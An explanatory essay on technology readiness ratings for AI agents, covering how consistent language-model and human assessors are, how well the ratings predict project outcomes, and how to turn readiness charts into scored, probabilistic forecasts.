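McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The Census question covers AI of any kind at firms of all sizes, while McKinsey's 40% covers agents at large firms. The 40% and the 37% may also describe different groups of firms, so they don't show that nearly every company that scales up agents makes money from them. In McKinsey's figures, use grew by nearly half in a year without a matching rise in the number of firms that noticed a difference in their profits.

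One possible reason is that firms often have to reorganise work before they benefit from a new tool. Another is the cost of checking the tool's work. Suppose the refund agent saves five minutes on each of 1,000 refunds a month. At £15 an hour, that time is worth £1,250. If the software and the employees who check it cost £1,500 a month, the shop loses £250 a month, even though the agent works as promised and may well deserve its level 9.

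Low use is weak evidence against readiness for a similar reason. Hsu and colleagues argue that adoption in finance lags behind what agents can do partly because regulators and customers have no easy way to assess the agents. A bank may leave a good agent unused because it can't prove to them that the agent is good.

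## How consistent are readiness ratings, and how well do they predict?

A readiness rating will persuade a regulator or a customer only if a second assessor would give the same agent about the same rating. Few researchers seem to have checked whether assessors agree when they rate AI systems. Most of the recent evidence comes from small tests in which language models rate written descriptions.

### Agreement between language models

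Vasquez and colleagues had one model, Qwen3:32B, rate ten master's and doctoral theses in four ways. Three used a single prompt, and the fourth used RAIL, the panel of AI "experts" that applies the unified scale.

| Method | Average level | Range | Theses at level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single prompt | 4.7 | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| Joint Research Centre version, single prompt | 6.2 | 4 to 7 | 6 |
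| Unified scale, single prompt | 4.7 | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| Unified scale, panel | 4.5 | 3 to 5 | 0 |

The panel and the Joint Research Centre version gave the same level to only two theses and differed by two or more levels on seven others. In one case, the single model gave an algorithm level 7 because the algorithm had reconstructed the shape of one real object with a real camera. The model's output described one object as limited evidence, but the rating stayed at 7.

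Vasquez and colleagues consider the 6.2 inflated, since student theses rarely end one step from deployment. This is plausible, but no experts rated the theses, so we can't tell which average was more accurate. The result is also weak evidence of how people would apply the Joint Research Centre's version, because the test used only one fairly small model with a single prompt for that version. Each method ran only once. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, so a second full run to check whether its ratings were consistent would have taken around 22 minutes.

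Two other projects did compare language models with experts. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Betancourt and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on about 2,500 examples to build an assistant that estimates TRLs through conversation. In a test on eight real prototypes, the assistant matched the experts' rating on four, was one level off on three and was further off on one. With so few prototypes, its true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

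*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI models that control robots, compares language-model ratings with expert ratings of three such models. The language models rarely credited a robot model with something the expert had not, but more often missed something the expert had credited. The survey therefore treats its automatic ratings as cautious lower limits, which is reasonable, though the comparison covers only three robot models.

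Coming within one level of an expert is also easier than it sounds. Someone who rated all ten theses a 5 without reading them would have matched the panel exactly on six and come within one level on nine. A useful test needs technologies spread across the whole scale.

### The same agent with different evidence

Naik and colleagues ran a more thorough test of consistency on AgentStripes, their scheme for rating how well developers have built an agent. A panel of three AI judges rated 30 public agents. Another panel judged the same files and gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level. When a panel judged 22 of the agents from a different selection of files, only 11 got the same level as before.

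Raw counts flatter a scheme like this, because most of the agents ended up at zero stripes or one, and two panels that guessed would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

*κ* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the observed share of agreements and *q* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the 27 of 30, kappa was 0.79. For the 11 of 22, it was 0.09, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 45% of the time.

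The individual ratings were much more consistent than the levels. When both panels rated a capability from different files, they gave the same rating 84.1% of the time. But in 116 of 871 comparisons, only one panel had seen enough to rate the capability, and a single missing rating for a required safeguard can change an agent's level.

The cause was that the judges saw a fixed amount of material, which software had chosen largely by file name. In all 22 cases where the original panel couldn't rate a required capability, the agent's files contained the missing material but the software had left it out. The comparison changed the judges as well as the files, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the files. However, Naik and colleagues also had new judges rate eight agents from unchanged files, and all eight levels stayed the same.

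Agreement was also poor on some of the checks that matter most for agents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three judges in the original panel was 0.22 on whether an agent makes its failures visible and 0.37 on whether it keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may share blind spots. High agreement among them shows the procedure is repeatable, but human raters might still disagree with them all.

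For a buyer, this means the list of evidence is part of the rating. If two assessors disagree about the refund agent, they should compare the evidence they each read before they argue about the definitions.

### Optimism and disagreement among people

Human assessors can be biased. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed staff at seven organisations that develop technology, including NASA, the defence company Raytheon and the oil company BP. An engineering manager at the farm machinery maker John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". Sometimes the technology's lead has to make the assessment because they know it in the most detail. Assessors may also be tempted by competition for money, a wish to avoid scrutiny, and awareness of how much they have already invested, according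 to Olechowski and colleagues.

Honest assessors can disagree too. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer would ask for a physical test where another, who had read the same definition, thought a simulation would do. Alstom, which builds power systems, had at least three versions of the scale across its divisions. Even at NASA, according to an interviewee, it was unsettled whether a level 9 vehicle drops to a lower level when engineers replace one small part with a less mature one. NASA's written guidance suggests that it does.

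Assessors may also disagree about which technologies need a rating. In December 2017, GAO reported that the US Navy had understated the technical risk of one of its programmes by defining "critical technology" more narrowly than GAO does. Even if the Navy had rated every technology on its list correctly, the ratings could still have been misleading because the list left some technologies out.

These accounts show how disagreement arises, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require two teams to rate the same technologies separately, and neither the interviews nor GAO's finding provides such a comparison.

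Subjectivity ranked ninth among 15 known problems with the scale in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016). Respondents repeatedly saw five of the problems and chose the most critical and the least critical. The 113 people who finished chose subjectivity as the most critical 123 times and as the least critical 106 times, so opinion was divided.

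The top complaint was that the scale rates parts separately and gives no guidance on whether they will work together. The third was that it has no clear procedure for rating a system after a part or its surroundings have changed. Most respondents worked in aerospace, defence and government, but both complaints apply at least as strongly to an agent whose provider may replace its model every few months.

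### Do low ratings predict trouble?

There is some evidence that readiness levels predict how projects turn out. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached level 7 or higher when system development began finished almost on time and on budget. Development costs for the others grew by 32% on average, and they finished 20 months late. A second study, of 37 weapon systems, also linked technology maturity to delays.

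The link between reaching level 7 early and finishing on time may partly reflect how hard the task is, since a programme with an easy task is likely to do both. Olechowski and colleagues also mention research that found no significant link between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. These findings can both be true if immature technology causes delays and assessing it doesn't make it more mature.

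This evidence suggests that a company building a product around an immature agent should expect overruns. It doesn't help predict which new abilities agents will have in three years, which is what many readers of AI ratings want to know.

### Forecasting from the shape of a chart

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that their readiness-versus-generality charts can help with that second kind of prediction. They read a steep drop in the curve as a need for new fundamental research, which implies that a discovery is missing and progress will be slow. If the curve is fairly flat, the basic ideas probably exist already and progress should be smoother. They point out that raising a benchmark score from 70% to 80% is usually a matter of time, whereas going from readiness level 1 to level 7 often takes more than steady improvement.

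They also offer a more pessimistic interpretation of a flat curve. If no step has reached level 9, then no product has succeeded, and there may be no industry with the money and staff to finish the work. Self-driving cars were an exception because wealthy carmakers already existed. A forecaster who has only the chart can't tell which interpretation is right.

A more serious weakness, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge, is that the shape depends on where the assessors divide the steps. Suppose a technology has three steps, at levels 9, 8 and 2. The fall from 8 to 2 looks like a missing discovery. If the assessors split the last step and rate the easier half at 5, the levels become 9, 8, 5 and 2, and two moderate falls replace the steep one. The forecast then changes from slow to steady progress, even though the technology is the same.

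Dividing a step can still help developers, because sales of an easier product, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, can pay for work on harder ones.

### The test of virtual assistants

The best opportunity to test this method came when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That May, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had published a chart that rated virtual assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, in three steps. Assistants that answered fixed written questions on one subject were at level 9, and those that handled spoken requests on many subjects were at level 7 to 9. The ratings then fell steeply, to level 1 to 3 for fully open-ended assistants.

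The open-ended step required an assistant to hold a professional conversation on any topic, follow irony, emotion, tone of voice and meaningful pauses, and learn its user's habits and needs. It did not require complicated reasoning or sophisticated decisions, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assigned to other technologies. Today's assistants go well beyond the definition in reasoning and decision-making, but they meet its actual requirements unevenly. The ratings below are working judgements.

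| Part of the definition | How far assistants meet it in 2026 | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation on any topic | Largely met, in products that hundreds of millions of people use every week | 8 to 9 |
| Irony, emotion, tone and pauses | Partly met, with more success in text than in the timing of live speech | 5 to 7 |
| Learning a user's habits | Partly met, since products can store facts and preferences, but developers appear to have published little about how well they learn routines | 5 to 7 |
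| Anticipating what a user needs | Mostly unmet, since models that watch live video still often speak at the wrong moment or stay silent | 3 to 4 |

Under the minimum rule, the complete step is still at level 3 to 4, barely above its 2022 rating. The definition is somewhat unclear about whether anticipation is required, because the heading includes it but in the text an assistant only "may be proactive". If anticipation is optional, the step rises to level 5 to 7.

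The 2022 rating was therefore defensible for the complete definition, but too low for conversation alone. Developers could build on OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, and prototypes that could chat about most subjects already existed, which supports a rating of at least level 4. ChatGPT began as a free research preview, which counts as level 7 at most under the rule for beta releases. The readiness of conversation rose about three levels in roughly six months.

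The larger error was in the implied pace, since anyone who followed the rule about steep falls would have expected a long wait for open-ended conversation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did write that the step "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs" because of high investment and the popularity of existing assistants, and that large technology companies can turn a new technique into a product in less than a year. Their commentary was better than their rule, but it allowed for both slow and fast progress, so it is hard to count as a successful forecast. Two years earlier, *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) had described the assistants of the time as still far from some of what people had imagined.

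The chart was misleading for two reasons. First, it used one number to rate several abilities that later developed at very different speeds. Second, the missing discovery was already largely available in the large language models that other researchers were building for many purposes. The 2022 report rated a related technology, models that learn from text, images and sound together, at level 3 to 5 on a separate chart. A forecaster who looks only at the chart for the finished product can easily miss a component that is about to change it.

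Driving and negotiation provide two further comparisons.

| Technology | TRL in 2022 | Pace the chart implied | TRL in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended assistants | 1 to 3, after a steep fall | Slow | 8 to 9 for conversation, 3 to 4 for anticipation |
| Driving without a person, in certain conditions | 4 to 7, most often 5, on a fairly flat curve | Steady | 8 to 9 for taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix, lower in most other settings |
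| Negotiation where some participants may lie | 1 to 3, after a steep fall | Slow | 3 to 4 |

The method did reasonably well on driving and negotiation but badly on the technology that changed most. This is a weak test because it covers only three cases and because the 2026 ratings are judgements made with knowledge of the old ones.

### How long do technologies spend between levels?

Using a readiness level to predict a date requires knowing how long technologies usually take to move from one level to the next. There appears to be no large record of these times for AI. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reconstruct the history of one technology, voice assistants that handle requests on many subjects.

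| Period | What developers had | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Speech recognition on personal computers, without conversation | 1 to 3 |
| 2000s | Google's voice search from 2002, and IBM's early tests of Watson, a system built to win a television quiz | 3 to 7 |
| 2010s | Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Amazon Echo | 7 to 9 |

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, the technology rose from about level 2 to about level 8, or one level every 3.3 years. At that pace, an assistant at level 3 in 2022 would have reached level 7 around 2035, but ChatGPT reached level 7 for conversation in 2022. Such averages are also questionable because levels are ranks, and the steps between them may not be equal.

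Examples from industry vary just as widely. In consumer electronics, according to Olechowski and colleagues, a new technology can take two or three years to develop, while companies often launch a new version of a product within 12 months of the last one. At BP, a large safety device called a blowout preventer counted as level 3 because nobody had tested its new valves under the sea. An engineering manager said a session in a pressure chamber could raise the valves to level 5 very quickly. The blowout preventer might be ready for the next stage in weeks, while another device at level 3 might need a material that nobody has invented.

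The TRL scale doesn't contain the information needed to calculate when a technology will reach the next level. That depends on how hard the remaining problems are, who is paying to solve them, how long the tests take and whether anyone has to grant permission. This is also why GAO describes a readiness assessment as an evaluation at a specific point in time. In Tomaschek and colleagues' survey of users of the scale, the lack of a measure of how likely a technology is to progress ranked fifth among the 15 problems, and the lack of a measure of the effort required ranked seventh.

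### What should a forecaster add?

Some companies have added their own measures. For a project with more than 500 components, BP's managers saw a chart that sorted the components by readiness level and by whether development would be easy, moderate or hard. Alstom used the readiness level as one of several inputs when estimating the probability of technical success, which it plotted against the expected commercial reward. Both approaches distinguish the BP valve from the unknown material, though neither produces a date.

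For AI agents, recent trends are probably the most useful addition. On the long computer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, full completion rose from 20.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 to either 31.43% or 44.33% with Claude Opus 5, depending on which listed result the forecaster uses. A percentage can't keep doubling, so it is better to extend the odds of success, which rose from 0.26 to either 0.46 or 0.80. If the next model raised the odds by the same factor, it would complete about 45% or 71% of the tasks. To reach the next readiness level, unsupervised computer use still needs to complete "most long tasks", and only 71% would count as that. Two points are a poor basis for a trend, and the tests differed slightly, so a careful forecaster would report the whole range from 45% to 71% and expect to be wrong fairly often.

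Assessors should also track trends across the whole chart. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of smartphones. Once nearly everyone owned one, a measure of ownership would have shown no progress for ten years, even though phones were taking over more tasks. Similarly, an assessor who tracks only the refund agent's simplest step would see a 9 every year and miss the agent's spread to other shops.

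Investment matters because somebody has to pay for the missing tests. If the refund agent's developers have signed up three other shops and have money for a year of trials, a move from level 4 to level 7 for that wider claim is quite likely. The same move isn't likely for the same agent if they are still waiting for a grant. Funding can also be lost, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues name financial crises and a loss of market enthusiasm among the events that can break a trend.

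Finally, a forecast needs a probability and a deadline. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues forecast that flying maintenance robots would reach level 9 within three to five years. This is much easier to check than "looks promising" because it names a level and a period, but readers can't tell whether the researchers were 55% or 95% sure.

Writing down the steps helps, because a result that depends on several likely steps can itself be unlikely. Suppose the refund agent's developers have a 90% chance of building a realistic copy of another shop's system this year. If they do, the agent has an 80% chance of passing its tests there. If it passes, there is a 70% chance that a shop will agree to a live trial. The chance of reaching level 7 by this route is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

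Once the deadline has passed, the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 over many forecasts has added nothing.

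A forecast can be scored only if people agree on whether the level was reached. A bet that at least one of the ten theses would reach level 7 would have won under the Joint Research Centre version, where six reached it, and lost under the other three methods, where none did. A forecast about an agent should therefore name the claim, the scale, the rater and the date.
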